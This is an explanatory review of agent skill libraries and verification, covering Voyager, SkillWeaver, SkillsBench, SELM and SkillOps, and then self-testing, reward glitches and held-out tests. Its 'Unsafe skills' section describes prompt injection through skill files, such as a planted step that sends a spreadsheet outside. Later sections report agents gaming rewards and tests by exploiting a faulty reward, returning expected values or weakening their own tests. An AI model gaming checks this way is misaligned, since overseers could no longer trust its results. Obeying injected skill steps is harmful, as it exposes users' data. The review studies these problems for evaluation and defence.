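Nearly every run of the three models smelted iron under both conditions, because iron is common and caves often expose it. If the same holds for Voyager, the hidden information helped fairly little with its iron tools but may have helped a lot with its diamond sword. Diamonds can still be found without that information. Of 30 people with the same abilities and the same restricted information, 22 completed the diamond stage, compared with 11 of 30 attempts by the model.

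Voyager also depends on the written description of its surroundings. In a test by Yu and Lu, it found a river in two of three attempts. When they removed details that human players can't normally see, such as the name of the landscape and the exact coordinates, it failed all three times. Voyager also lost little when its character died, because Wang and colleagues' software brought the character back nearby with its inventory intact.

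Wang and colleagues say they used high-level controls because they wanted to study how GPT-4 could keep learning, not how to see a 3D world or move through it. They avoided comparisons with agents that play from screen images, which they considered unfair. AutoGPT and the other agents they compared played in the same setting as Voyager, so the controls don't explain Voyager's lead. But Voyager learned only part of the task of mining diamonds, because the controls included code people had already written to find them.

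### Past the item list

The Voyager paper calls its agent open-ended, and the agent kept finding new items over its 160 rounds. But Minecraft has a fixed list of items, so an agent that only collects new ones must eventually run out and would then need other kinds of task. The experiment's 160 rounds are too few to show what happens as the agent nears that limit.

In 2025, Smyth and Suglia introduced VoyagerVision, a version of Voyager whose prompts also encourage building. Across twelve runs, it built an average of 2.75 different structures in 50 rounds and succeeded in 39% of its building tasks. In the 50 attempts that Smyth and Suglia checked by hand, ten for each structure, it built seven poles, six staircases, two walls, two pyramids and one Nether portal.

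Smyth and Suglia's prompt described the staircase, which looks harder to build than a wall, as three pillars of different heights. The prompt for the wall had no such hint, and they think this difference may explain the result. Here people made the new kind of task possible and apparently also did some of the planning.

Other researchers train a network to play from the screen. Yi and colleagues point out that such a network has to find its own targets, without a handwritten function that locates ore. Training it also takes far more play. Yu and Lu put it at 100,000 to 100 million steps for two earlier systems, against tens or hundreds for Voyager and ADAM, although the trained networks' steps are much smaller. The network's skills are spread through its weights, so nobody can copy one into another agent the way Wang and colleagues copied Voyager's skills into AutoGPT.

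Agents that learn through training still need a sound verifier. Video PreTraining, a 2022 method, first trains a network on recordings of people playing and then rewards it for obtaining useful items. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how one such agent found a glitch that triggered the reward for a crafting table without producing a usable table. The agent kept collecting this reward and had trouble learning to make better items, which require a usable table. The glitch did not appear when training started from a network trained mainly on the first few minutes of human games, in which players regularly make crafting tables.

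People still choose the goals in much of this work. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes agents that practise inside a world model, a network that predicts how the game will respond to their actions. Its Minecraft agent trains on 20 listed tasks, from mining a log to using an iron pickaxe, and the researchers measure its progress by a sequence of twelve items ending with a diamond. The list resembles the ten-step route that Wang and colleagues wrote for comparison.

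The strongest recent claim is the title of a 2026 paper by Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, which refers to Google's newest model. Yi and colleagues group the system with Voyager and other agents that act through ready-made tools, and cite it when explaining that such tools can still read hidden parts of the world. Finishing the game would require much more than making a diamond sword. To know how much the agents achieved themselves, someone would have to repeat the run with tools that can't detect what is hidden behind rock.

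## Do skill libraries help outside Minecraft?

In Minecraft, a skill for smelting iron keeps working as long as the game stays the same, and the agent can usually check the inventory to see whether it worked. Outside the game, a website redesign can break a skill, and there is no comparably simple way to check whether a treatment plan is sound. Skill libraries have spread beyond Minecraft anyway, first as functions for using websites and later as instruction files for coding and office agents.

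Agents score considerably higher when they have skills written by experts or experience with earlier tasks. There is much weaker evidence that they gain more from turning that experience into a skill library than from keeping a record of past tasks in their context window.

### Functions for using websites

*SkillWeaver* (Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) applies Voyager's approach to the web. Its agent controls a browser through Playwright, a library of functions for opening pages, clicking and typing, and each skill is a Python function that combines such steps. One skill, `identify_pill`, looks up a pill on Drugs.com. It opens the site's pill identifier, accepts the terms, enters the imprint (the letters or numbers stamped on the pill), selects a colour and shape, and presses the search button. Unlike Voyager's functions, it takes the imprint, colour and shape as arguments, so it can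 look up any pill on the site.

The agent explores one site at a time. GPT-4o receives a screenshot and a text outline of the page, and proposes a short task that the existing skills don't cover, such as finding a product's customer reviews. The agent attempts the task, and a separate call to a language model judges the attempt from the screenshots, the list of actions and any error messages. If the attempt is judged successful, the model rewrites the successful steps as a function. The scaffold then tests the function by running it, with arguments the model makes up if needed, and the model repairs it if it fails. In one repair, recorded in the notes inside `identify_pill`, the model found a more specific way to select a button because the word "Search" matched several on the page.

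Each site got 160 rounds of this. On WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on imitation shopping, forum, mapping and similar sites, the finished libraries raised GPT-4o's success rate from 22.6% to 29.8%. On four live websites, the rate rose from 40.2% to 56.2%, but that test had only 57 tasks, so the gain was from 23 successes to 32, and one of the four sites showed no gain. GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper model, also improved on WebArena when it used the functions GPT-4o had written, going from 9.2% to 14.1%. Cai and colleagues found the same pattern with their tool makers, although GPT-4o-mini with the library still did far worse than GPT-4o without it.

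These results don't show that storing code caused the gain, because the agent with skills had practised on every site and the agent without them had not. Some of the gain may come from knowing the site. A fairer comparison would have let the agent without skills explore for the same 160 rounds and keep written notes. SteP, an earlier system that uses workflows people wrote for these sites, scored 33.0% on WebArena, slightly more than the agent with the self-made library.

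A good function is also useless if the model overlooks it or calls it with the wrong input. When asked to save a hamburger recipe, GPT-4o overlooked a stored recipe-search function that would have found one. In another task it chose the right function but searched for "chocolate chip, -nuts", which returned nothing.

### From functions to instruction files

In October 2025 Anthropic published a looser format called Agent Skills, which Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, now supports alongside Anthropic's own Claude Code. A skill in this format is a folder. It must contain a file named `SKILL.md`, with a name, a one-line description and instructions in ordinary language, and it may also contain scripts, templates or reference documents. For the analyst's weekly spreadsheet, the folder might hold a script, `clean_sales.py`, and this file:

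```
---
name: clean-sales
description: Cleans weekly sales spreadsheets with mixed
  date formats, repeated rows and amounts stored as text.
---
1. Run scripts/clean_sales.py on the spreadsheet.
2. List any row whose date the script can't read.
   Do not delete it.
3. Compare the total with the bank statement. If they
   differ, report the difference and stop.
```

The scaffold loads the skill in stages. At the start of a task, the context window contains only the names and descriptions of the installed skills. If the model selects a skill based on its description, it requests the file, and the scaffold returns the full instructions. The model runs the script or opens a reference document only at the step that requires it.

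Loading skills in stages saves a lot of space. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *SkillsBench* that a typical `SKILL.md` is about 1,200 tokens long, so a thousand of them would overflow even a million-token window. A thousand one-line descriptions of 30 tokens each would take up only 30,000 tokens. But the model now chooses which skills to open, whereas in Voyager the scaffold picked them, and the model will probably never open a skill with a vague description, even if the skill is excellent.

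The format caught on quickly. Li and colleagues counted about 37,000 skills in public collections in January 2026 and two million a few months later. They removed duplicates only within each collection, so the true number is lower. Of the roughly 767,000 skills they managed to download, 60% consisted only of a `SKILL.md` file.

Most of today's skills are therefore not programs, so they lose some of the advantages that made code attractive. For example, a test suite can check `clean_sales.py` directly but not a paragraph of advice. To find out whether the advice helps, someone has to give an agent the same tasks with and without it and compare the results.

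### Skills that experts write

SkillsBench makes this comparison. Reviewers accepted 87 of the 400 tasks that contributors submitted. The tasks cover eight fields, including finance, cybersecurity, natural science and office work. By the benchmark's estimates, 81 of them would take a human specialist at least an hour. Each task comes with data, a set of skills and automatic tests. The instruction never mentions the skills, so the agent has to find them itself. Reviewers rejected skills that contained file names, numbers or commands from the solution, since an agent could have passed by copying them.

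Li and colleagues ran 18 combinations of model and scaffold on every task, three times with the skills and three times without. The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, which closes about a quarter of the gap to a perfect score. All 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points, which would be hard to explain as luck.

The gain was largest in natural science, at 28.8 points, and smallest in software engineering and mathematics, at 11.6 and 9.7. This makes sense if skills mostly supply procedures that models did not learn in training, because their training data includes huge amounts of code and mathematics. Results also depended on the scaffold. With skills, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 61.2% of tasks in Claude Code but 53.1% in OpenHands, an open-source scaffold.

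Skills can also do harm. Agents did worse with them on 13 of the 87 tasks. Some of these skills prescribed an elaborate procedure where a simple one would have worked, or led the agent away from a better method that it would have chosen by itself. Thoroughness didn't pay either. Skills of ordinary length came with gains of 21.5 points, whereas the longest and most exhaustive ones added 0.7. (The long ones may belong to harder tasks, so this is only suggestive.)

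An ordinary user should expect a gain of less than 16.6 points, because Li and colleagues selected tasks and skills that favored a large gain. They asked for tasks that are much easier with skills, and reviewers dropped those on which the skills made no measurable difference. The skills came from the top quarter for quality and averaged 10.1 out of 12 on the team's scale, against 6.2 for public skills in general. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) adds that nearly all the evidence comes from tests in which someone had already picked the right skill and the agent had no memory of earlier work. It proposes a benchmark that would compare no skill, a hand-picked skill, and a free choice from an installed library, each with and without memory.

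### Skills that the agent writes for itself

For three of the agents, Li and colleagues added a condition in which the agent wrote its own skills. In one session, the agent read the task and wrote the skills, using Anthropic's skill for writing skills. In a fresh session, it then attempted the task with only the skills it had written. The table gives the pass rate without skills and the change in percentage points under each condition.

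| Agent | No skills | Expert skills | Self-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | +18.2 | −8.1 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | +19.7 | −11.3 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | +24.8 | −11.5 |

All three agents would have done better with no skills. In the records, Li and colleagues found skills that the agents never opened in the second session, skills with confidently worded but wrong instructions, and cases where writing the skills interfered with solving the task.

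This result counts against the idea that a model can improve by writing down what it already knows. It is weak evidence about learning from experience, because the agent was told not to solve the task in the first session. The agent therefore had no successes or failures to draw on when it wrote the skill, and the skill wasn't tested before the second session used it. Voyager, by contrast, runs and judges each program before storing it.

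Practice with reliable scores seems to make a large difference. In *SELM* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), an agent attempts training tasks, sees its scores and revises its skills over several rounds, while the model's weights stay fixed. On tasks from SkillsBench, Claude Opus 4.6 fully solved 31.5% without skills, 34.5% with a skill it wrote in one go, and 50.7% with the library it developed through practice. The skill written without practice gave a small gain here, whereas Li and colleagues found a loss.

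The two sets of figures come from different set-ups, and possibly from different tasks. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) reports that eight of the 87 tasks in one version of SkillsBench were missing from an earlier set of 86. The comparison within Hu and colleagues' experiment is more reliable because the model and scoring stayed the same. But the practice depended on automatic tests that people had written for the benchmark, and most office work has no such tests.

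### Does a library add anything to experience?

An agent that has done 50 tasks might do better on the next one because it has a skill library, or just because it remembers the earlier tasks. In *ContinualSkillBench*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment that can separate these two effects. They arranged 100 tasks in each of five fields (law, finance, healthcare, mathematics and office work) roughly from easy to hard, and later tasks often require the same skills as earlier ones. In finance, for example, the agent starts with simple calculations, then does market analysis and finally makes strategic decisions. After each task, the agent receives feedback and may write new skills or edit old ones.

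The tests used GPT-4o, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.7. In 13 of the 15 pairings of model and field, agents scored higher when they worked through the tasks in sequence than when they started fresh on each one. Counting only tasks on which the agent produced a valid answer both ways, it was 14 of 15. The average gain was about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 16% of the score for isolated tasks, though some fields gained only slightly.

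Guan and colleagues then ran a version of the agent that kept the record of its earlier tasks and feedback but could not write or change skills. They tested it with two models and in three fields.

| Model and field | Isolated tasks | Record only | Record and library |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, law | 0.585 | 0.615 | 0.629 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, finance | 0.435 | 0.482 | 0.495 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, healthcare | 0.379 | 0.655 | 0.614 |
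| Opus 4.7, law | 0.556 | 0.608 | 0.595 |
| Opus 4.7, finance | 0.414 | 0.398 | 0.442 |
| Opus 4.7, healthcare | 0.422 | 0.658 | 0.631 |
| Mean | 0.465 | 0.569 | 0.568 |

On average the library added nothing. Scores were higher with it in three rows and lower in three, and the differences were small compared with the gain from having a record at all. GPT-5.3-Codex went from 32% to 86% on healthcare questions with one exact answer, with or without a library. Much of such a large gain after some feedback probably came from learning what form the answers should take.

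Explicit skills did better on some kinds of task. On questions with one exact answer, the agents with a library scored higher in five of the six comparisons and equal in the other. On tasks that a program checks, they were ahead in three, level in two and behind in one. On open-ended tasks, which a language model graded against a list of criteria, the agents with only a record did better in five of six. Guan and colleagues suggest that a written skill keeps the agent to a fixed procedure or output format, and that this rigidity hurts when a task needs a fresh approach. This is plausible, but the scores imply that the libraries brought only seven more correct answers out of 158 exact-answer questions.

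The experiment also didn't test libraries where they should matter most, which is when an agent no longer has room for its full record. The agents with a library kept their record as well, so Guan and colleagues measured what a library adds to a record, not how well it would replace one. An agent may still have room for its full record after 100 tasks, but it would not after 10,000, and a few dozen good skills might then be far more useful than the part that still fits. The table doesn't show that libraries are useless over long periods, but it does show that an agent's improvement over a series of tasks is not evidence that its library is working.

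### Storing skills without reusing them

*Library Learning Doesn't* (2024) examined TroVE, which writes Python functions while solving problems, and LEGO-Prover, which stores lemmas, the small proven statements used as steps in larger proofs. Both systems scored better than versions without a library, but the paper found that neither directly reused its stored tools. Indirect reuse, such as modeling a new lemma on a stored one, could not fully explain the gains either.

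A library system can score better without reusing any stored functions because it usually does more work, such as making extra calls to the model or breaking a problem into parts before solving it. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) argue in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, a follow-up on LEGO-Prover, that the baseline without a library should get the same amount of computation, and that researchers should examine an agent's behavior as well as its accuracy. By those standards, SkillWeaver's comparison falls short because of the unequal practice. Voyager's new-world test does better because its published programs visibly call one another.

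Newer models do reuse their skills, though some much more than others. In Guan and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.3-Codex built a fairly small library and used it often. GPT-4o, the weakest of the three models, stored more skills but used them less. It tended to write a separate skill for each narrow case, while GPT-5.3-Codex combined several experiences into one procedure. With the sales spreadsheets, GPT-4o's approach would produce `clean_march_sales`, `clean_april_sales` and so on, which wouldn't be much use for cleaning the May data.

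Neither the size of a skill library nor how often an agent opens its skills is a good measure of how much the agent has learned. Agents in SkillsBench usually found the skills supplied with a task but often still failed the task. Knowing whether a skill is worth keeping requires removing it and checking whether the results get worse.

### What goes wrong as a library grows

Suppose the analyst's agent has been saving skills for a year. It now has `clean_sales`, `tidy_sales_sheet` and `fix_sales_dates`, which do almost the same thing. The agent fixed a bug in one of them but not in the other two, and the model may pick any of the three. `clean_sales` used to return amounts in pounds and now returns pence, but `monthly_report` still treats them as pounds, so the monthly total is a hundred times too large, with no error message. Another skill downloads exchange rates from a website that has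 since changed its layout. Several skills have no test, so nobody knows whether they still work.

*SkillOps* (Song, Pu and Zhao, 2026) calls such defects "skill technical debt", after the programmers' term for shortcuts that cause trouble later. An agent can often work around a faulty skill during a task, but the fault stays in the library until something corrects it.

SkillOps keeps a structured description of each skill: what it needs before it can run, what it does, what it produces, how to check the result and how it is known to fail. From these descriptions the program works out which skills supply data to which others, and whether the formats match. It then rates each skill on five measures. Utility U is the share of recent calls in which the skill succeeded, redundancy R reflects how many near-copies it has, compatibility C is the share of its links to other skills where the formats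 match, failure risk F is how often it fails, and the gap G is 1 if the skill has no check and 0 if it has one. With equal weights that add up to one, a skill's health is

health = (U + (1 − R) + C + (1 − F) + (1 − G)) / 5

A skill scores (0.8 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.8 + 0) / 5 = 0.62 if it succeeds in 80% of its calls, has no copies, matches half of its links and has no check. Depending on which measure is low, SkillOps merges duplicates, repairs or retires the skill, adds a check, or inserts a small converter between two skills whose formats differ. It does all of this by fixed rules, with almost no calls to a language model.

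Song and colleagues tested SkillOps on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks such as finding an object and putting it somewhere. With its own planner, SkillOps solved 79.5% of the tasks, compared with 70.6% for the best competing method. Most of its success came from the planner. The success rate fell to 15.7% without the planner, but only to 71.9% without library maintenance. When the researchers gave a cleaned-up library to seven other agents and changed nothing else, those agents' success rates rose by between 0 and 2.9 percentage points.

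Decay itself also did less damage than one might expect. In another test, Song and colleagues added deliberately damaged copies to a library of 200 skills until it held 2,000, 90% of them defective. With no maintenance, the score of an agent that used a language model to choose its skills fell from 51.0% to 49.4%. The score of an agent that relied on keyword and similarity search fell further, from 43.4% to 35.9%. These results suggest that choosing skills carefully protects an agent better than regularly cleaning the library. However, the defects were artificial, the researchers had assembled the library themselves, and the planner received the correct details of each task, which a real agent would have to work out. A library that decays over years of real use could behave quite differently.

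SELM puts more weight on past results when it chooses skills. Each skill has a usefulness score u, which the scaffold updates after every batch of tasks:

new u = 0.6 × old u + 0.4 × average reward on tasks that used the skill

If a skill starts with a usefulness score of 0.5 and is involved only in failures, its score drops to 0.3 and then to 0.18. The scaffold ranks skills for a new task by 0.4 times their relevance plus 0.6 times their usefulness. A very relevant skill with a poor record (relevance 0.9, usefulness 0.2) scores 0.48, so it ranks below a less relevant skill with a better record (0.7 and 0.6), which scores 0.64. Because the agent normally receives three skills at once and all three share the credit, a useless skill can get a high usefulness score if it often appears with a useful one.

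The scaffold also tests every revised library on a separate set of tasks before accepting it. This test was the most important part. On a benchmark of spreadsheet tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 44.3% with no skills and 56.5% with the full method. When Hu and colleagues removed the test and accepted every revision, the score fell to 42.5%, slightly below the score with no skills. It fell less when the method ignored past usefulness in choosing skills (49.2%) or allowed retired skills to return (50.4%).

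Adding skills didn't always improve results here either. In a run with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much smaller model, the library doubled from five skills to ten and the score stayed at 17.5%. The score rose to 30% in the next round, when the agent added two skills and marked down four. An agent that learns from experience evidently needs some way to reject its own bad ideas, and SELM has one because the benchmark supplies trustworthy scores.

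### Unsafe skills

Agents follow the instructions in skill files, which makes these files a convenient place for prompt injection. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email. Models can learn to be suspicious of web pages, but an agent has to trust its own skills to use them. If an attacker added a fourth step to the `clean-sales` file that sends the spreadsheet to an outside address, the agent might carry it out as a normal part of the job. An attached script could do the same without the model ever reading the code.

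*Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of 124 papers, cites research on personal agents with wide access to their users' accounts, in which skill files became a highly trusted route for such attacks. Sharing skills increases the danger because one bad file can reach many agents. Some systems also use many users' interactions to revise a common library, so a mistake or an attack in one place could spread to people who never installed anything new. The survey treats recording each skill's origin and being able to restore earlier versions as part of managing a library. These measures would help clean up after an attack but wouldn't reveal that a new skill is malicious.

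Skills that work as intended can also cause harm. While testing SkillWeaver on live websites, Zheng and colleagues noticed that the agent could take harmful actions, so they checked each action by hand before it ran. They also advise telling agents that explore live sites not to create accounts or contact people. An agent exploring a live site can't undo a message or a purchase by starting over, as a player can in Minecraft.

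### Training a model to make and use skills

All of these systems leave the model's weights unchanged and rely on prompts to get good skills from it. The alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make actions that led to high rewards more likely. SAGE, one of the systems in Li's survey, does this with skills stored as Python functions and uses rewards from the environment to judge them. Hu and colleagues mention SkillRL as another method that trains the model along with its skills. Training might correct GPT-4o's recurring mistakes, such as overlooking a function that fits or saving a new one for every narrow case.

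The benefit of a reusable skill comes later, so if the reward depends only on the present task, training would teach the model not to write one. The model therefore has to practise on series of related tasks, so that it gets credit when a function it wrote for one spreadsheet helps with a later one. The reward also has to be accurate. A faulty test used in training changes the weights and so can affect every skill the model writes afterwards, whereas a faulty test for a library lets in one bad skill. Li concludes from the published work that the verifier's quality materially affects how well this kind of training works.

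Some researchers train the skill into the model, usually as an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can attach to it. This removes the retrieval problem, because the agent has nothing to search for or load. But people can't read an adapter's weights, so they have to infer what it has learned from how the agent behaves. An adapter also works only with the model it belongs to, so an analyst who switches to a newer model would have to train the skill again.

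## Can an agent trust its own tests?

An agent's own tests help it find mistakes, but they are a poor basis for deciding which programs to keep. As with Voyager, accepting a broken program does more lasting damage than rejecting a working one, because the agent builds on everything it has accepted. The verifier therefore limits how much the agent can improve, however good the model is at writing code.

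### What a false pass costs

Suppose an agent writes 1,000 programs, 300 of them correct, and stores every program that passes its test. If the test passes 95% of the correct programs and 20% of the wrong ones, the library will hold 285 correct programs and 140 wrong ones, so only 67% of it works. A task that needs three independent skills succeeds only if all three work, which happens 0.67³ of the time, or about 30%.

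If a better test passes only 2% of the wrong programs, the agent stores 14 of them instead of 140. Then 95% of the library works, and the agent succeeds at the three-skill task about 87% of the time. For a task that needs ten skills, the better test raises the success rate from 2% to 62%. Reducing false rejections hardly improves reliability. If a test passed every right program but still passed 20% of the wrong ones, only 68% of the library would work.

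The same test also becomes less useful as tasks get harder. If only 5% of the programs are right, an agent whose test passes 20% of the wrong ones stores four wrong programs for every right one. Even with the test that has 2% false passes, only 71% of the programs in the library are right. An agent that keeps moving on to harder tasks therefore needs a better and better verifier to keep its library equally reliable.

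In real libraries, several skills may fail for the same reason, and some faulty skills, like Voyager's function for making planks, work part of the time. But the basic problem is the same.

### Stronger and weaker verifiers

Chen and colleagues rank the signals that guide self-improvement, from formal verifiers at the top to a model's assessment of its own work at the bottom. They observe that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger where the signal ranks higher. The order in the middle is less certain, because a good simulator can be a better guide than a thin set of tests.

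| Verifier | Tasks it covers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Mathematics and programs with a formal specification | Mistakes in the specification |
| Test suite | Code and other work with known correct results | Inputs and requirements that no test covers |
| Simulator | Games, robots, circuits and other systems a program can imitate | Differences between the simulation and reality |
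| Model as judge | Almost anything a model can read or see | Plausible mistakes, especially those the judge would make too |
| Model's own confidence | Any question the model can answer | Mistakes the model makes with confidence |

A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so its false-pass rate is close to zero. But it checks a program only against the written specification. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

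The most reliable verifiers cover the fewest tasks. A language model can be used to judge almost anything, including a market analysis that a proof checker can't assess, but its verdicts are less reliable.

Strong checks can also be slow. *GenAI for Systems* (2026) describes this problem in hardware design, where a model can produce a chip design quickly, but evaluating it takes many simulations or a slow formal proof. The paper proposes running fast, rough checks first and saving the slow ones for promising designs. This saves time, but the final decision still depends on how reliable the last check is.

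### When checking is easier than producing

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Factoring the product of two large primes can take enormous computing power, but checking a proposed pair of factors takes one multiplication. If a model can likewise recognise good answers more reliably than it produces them, it can write several and keep the best.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much this helps (they are not the team behind SkillOps). They define the generation–verification gap for a model f that writes answers and a model g that checks them:

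gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

J(f) is the average score of f's answers. The checker gives each answer a score, û_g, and the function w turns that score into a weight. In the simplest case, the weight is 1 for answers that pass and 0 for the rest, so f[w(û_g)] means f's answers after filtering. In the 1,000-program example, filtering raised the share of correct programs from 0.30 to 0.67, so the gap is 0.37. If f and g are the same model, the gap measures how much the model's own judgment adds to the average score.

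A model that is already right 99% of the time can have a gap of at most 0.01. Song and colleagues therefore also use a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room left for improvement and averages the results. For a single question with the same figures, the relative gap would be 0.37 / 0.70, or 0.53.

The experiments used models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, mostly on mathematics problems. Each model wrote 128 answers to each question and judged every one. The smallest models usually gained nothing from their own judgments. With some judging methods, such as giving a score with written reasons, the relative gap grew steadily as the computing power used in training increased.

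The absolute gains were modest. In one comparison, the largest Qwen-2 model gained 2.1 to 2.5 percentage points using any one of three checking methods, and 3.7 points when it kept only answers that passed all three. A model can do slightly better than its average by filtering its own answers, but the gain is much smaller than the 37 points in the example.

The type of task mattered too. On trivia questions, the largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% correctly, and its own judgments improved this by less than one point. This makes sense, because a model that doesn't know when a treaty was signed has little to check its answer against. The models tested date from 2023 and 2024, so the result may not hold for current ones. *The Future of Facts* (2026) has since revisited the gap for factual questions.

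A task that is easy to check in theory can still be too hard for a particular model to check. Anyone can check a finished Sudoku grid, for example, by looking for repeated numbers. Song and colleagues tested Qwen-2 models on four-by-four puzzles. The largest model solved 8.8% of them and gained 17 points by filtering its answers, but the smaller ones gained practically nothing. The researchers suggest that the smaller models lacked the reasoning to carry out the check.

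A program for the same job would take a few lines of code and make no mistakes. This is a strong reason for an agent to write a checker when the rules are clear, as long as someone has stated them correctly. No such program exists for a business plan, and it may take years to find out whether the plan works.

Song and colleagues also trained models repeatedly on answers the models themselves had approved. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, and the models' answers became less varied. Song and colleagues suggest that a model may reject rare correct answers and so settle on a common mistake. Part of the accuracy gain came from learning the required answer format, which is easy to mistake for better reasoning.

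### Asking a model to check its own answer

The simplest way to use a model as its own verifier is to ask it to review an answer and correct any mistakes. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that some of the reported gains from this method depended on experimenters using the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. This prevented the model from changing answers that were already right.

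Huang and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could correct its own answers to a sample of school mathematics problems. It got 95.5% right at first, 91.5% after one round of unaided review, and 89.0% after two. When the researchers used the correct answers to decide when to stop the review, it reached 97.5%. GPT-4 could correct some of its mistakes, but it could not reliably tell which answers needed correcting.

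GPT-3.5's score on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after it reviewed its answers once. When the correct answers were used to stop it from changing answers that were already right, its score rose to 89.7%. Part of that rise doesn't require better reasoning, because a model told that its first choice was wrong has fewer options left.

Huang and colleagues also compared a debate among copies of GPT-3.5 with a majority vote. When each method used nine answers, the debate scored 83.0% and the vote 88.2%. Any benefit from self-review therefore has to be compared with the benefit of using the same computing power for extra attempts.

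These results are from old models, and later evidence is more mixed. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in the reasoning of a range of open models and let them continue. The models often recovered within the same answer. So models can detect errors as they work, although a planted error may be easier to detect than one of the model's own.

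*The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025) examined longer runs of review. Three small models, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, each revised its own answers over ten rounds. The study included 144 of these sequences, covering arithmetic, code, explanations and reflective writing. In half of them, the model received one outside check in the third round, such as a calculation or fact.

DeVilling measured "informational change" mainly by how much of the text differed from one round to the next. In sequences without an outside check, this measure fell by 55%, from 0.193 in the first two rounds to 0.087 in the sixth and seventh. In sequences with a check, it was 28% higher just after the check than just before.

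A fall in this measure is not necessarily bad, since a model with a correct answer should stop changing it. Accuracy in arithmetic and code is more informative, and it stayed the same or fell slightly during unaided review. The rise in the measure after the check shows that the text changed more, but not that it improved. The study suggests that rereading soon stops producing anything new, at least in small models that are now old.

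Developers have largely accepted that a model's criticism of its own work should rest on outside evidence. Chen and colleagues report that almost every newer system in their survey uses such evidence, for instance by running the code or looking up a source. They also note that unaided self-correction can help with explicit requirements. For example, a model can check whether a summary mentions all five products even if it can't tell whether the summary's reasoning is sound.

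### How a search finds the holes in a test

A test is a proxy for what someone wants, and it nearly always passes some code it shouldn't. A single attempt may not produce such code, but an agent that keeps trying until something passes will tend to produce it eventually.

The more attempts an agent makes at a task, the lower its test's false-pass rate needs to be. Suppose a task is beyond the agent, so every program it writes is wrong, and each program has an independent 20% chance of passing the test. An agent allowed four attempts will then accept a wrong program 59% of the time. If the false-pass rate is 2%, this happens 8% of the time with four attempts and 64% of the time with 50.

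Picking the best of many versions has a similar effect. If 100 versions of an agent each have a 50% chance of solving any given task, and each tries 20 tasks, the best score will usually be 15 or 16, although no version is better than any other. The winner will probably solve about ten of the next 20. An agent that kept the winner and repeated the process could report progress indefinitely without improving.

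Detailed feedback speeds up the search. If a failed test for `clean_sales` reports that the total should be 4,312, the model can pass the test by returning that number. It doesn't have to intend to cheat, because the loop keeps changes that raise the score, and a change that exploits the test may be easier to find than one that does the work. For example, during training, the Minecraft agent kept triggering a faulty reward for a crafting table. At least one agent that modifies its own program has also raised its score without doing the task.

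Another easy way for an agent to pass its own tests is to change them. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways to do this: choosing easier cases, lowering the pass mark, or testing only a narrow part of the job. A test can also contain the same misunderstanding as the program. If the model treats every date in a spreadsheet as day-first, both `clean_sales` and its test will read 04/03 as 4 March even where it means 3 April, and the test will pass.

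### When the agent writes the tests

Guo and colleagues had each agent write a program to play one of five Atari video games and a second program to test it. The agent could revise both in each of ten rounds. The researchers then scored the final game-playing program in games hidden from the agent.

Seven models each wrote programs to play all five games. In all 35 cases, the agent's final score on its own tests was at least 0.70 out of 1, yet 15 of the final programs did worse than random play. GPT-5.5's programs got full marks on its own tests in every game, but its Pong program lost by the maximum 21 points and its Seaquest program scored nothing.

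The comparison with random play makes the results sound worse than they are. Six of the 15 cases were in Pong, where random play averages −20.7, close to the lowest possible score of −21. The hidden games also behaved differently from those the agents had practised on. For example, the game might repeat the previous move instead of making the one the program chose. An agent could hardly write a test for a change it didn't know about. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of poor testing and unfamiliar conditions, though the two often occur together when software is in real use.

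Some agents never found a good strategy, and others found one but later lost it. In one series of revisions with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the program's score in the video game Breakout fell from 17.6 to 7.5, rose to 18.1 and ended at 12.2. Every version got nearly full marks on the agent's own tests, so the tests didn't help the agent decide which one to keep.

Making the tests stricter did not reliably solve the problem. One rule allowed the agent to strengthen its tests but not weaken them, and another required each new program to beat a trivial program. Under each rule, four of six models scored lower in Breakout than they did with no rule. An agent can add many demanding tests without testing the situation that matters.

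Guo and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why an agent's own evidence may not be enough. Let α be the share of good changes that a check rejects, and β the share of bad changes that it accepts. If the check uses only what the agent can see, then

α + β ≥ 1 − TV

TV is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how different the agent's evidence looks after a good change and after a bad one. If the evidence looks the same in both cases, TV is 0, and no check can beat guessing. The first test in the example of the 1,000 programs had α = 0.05 and β = 0.20, which is possible only if TV is at least 0.75. Careful thought can make better use of the evidence, but it can't reduce the error rates below the limit set by TV. The limit doesn't show how informative an agent's evidence usually is, and an agent that can run thorough tests may have excellent evidence.

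### Keeping one test out of reach

An obvious remedy is a held-out test, which the agent can't see or change. The best of the 100 equal agents would lose its apparent lead on 20 new tasks. The SELM experiments on skill libraries used a separate set of tasks to decide whether to accept each revision, and removing that step eliminated the whole gain.

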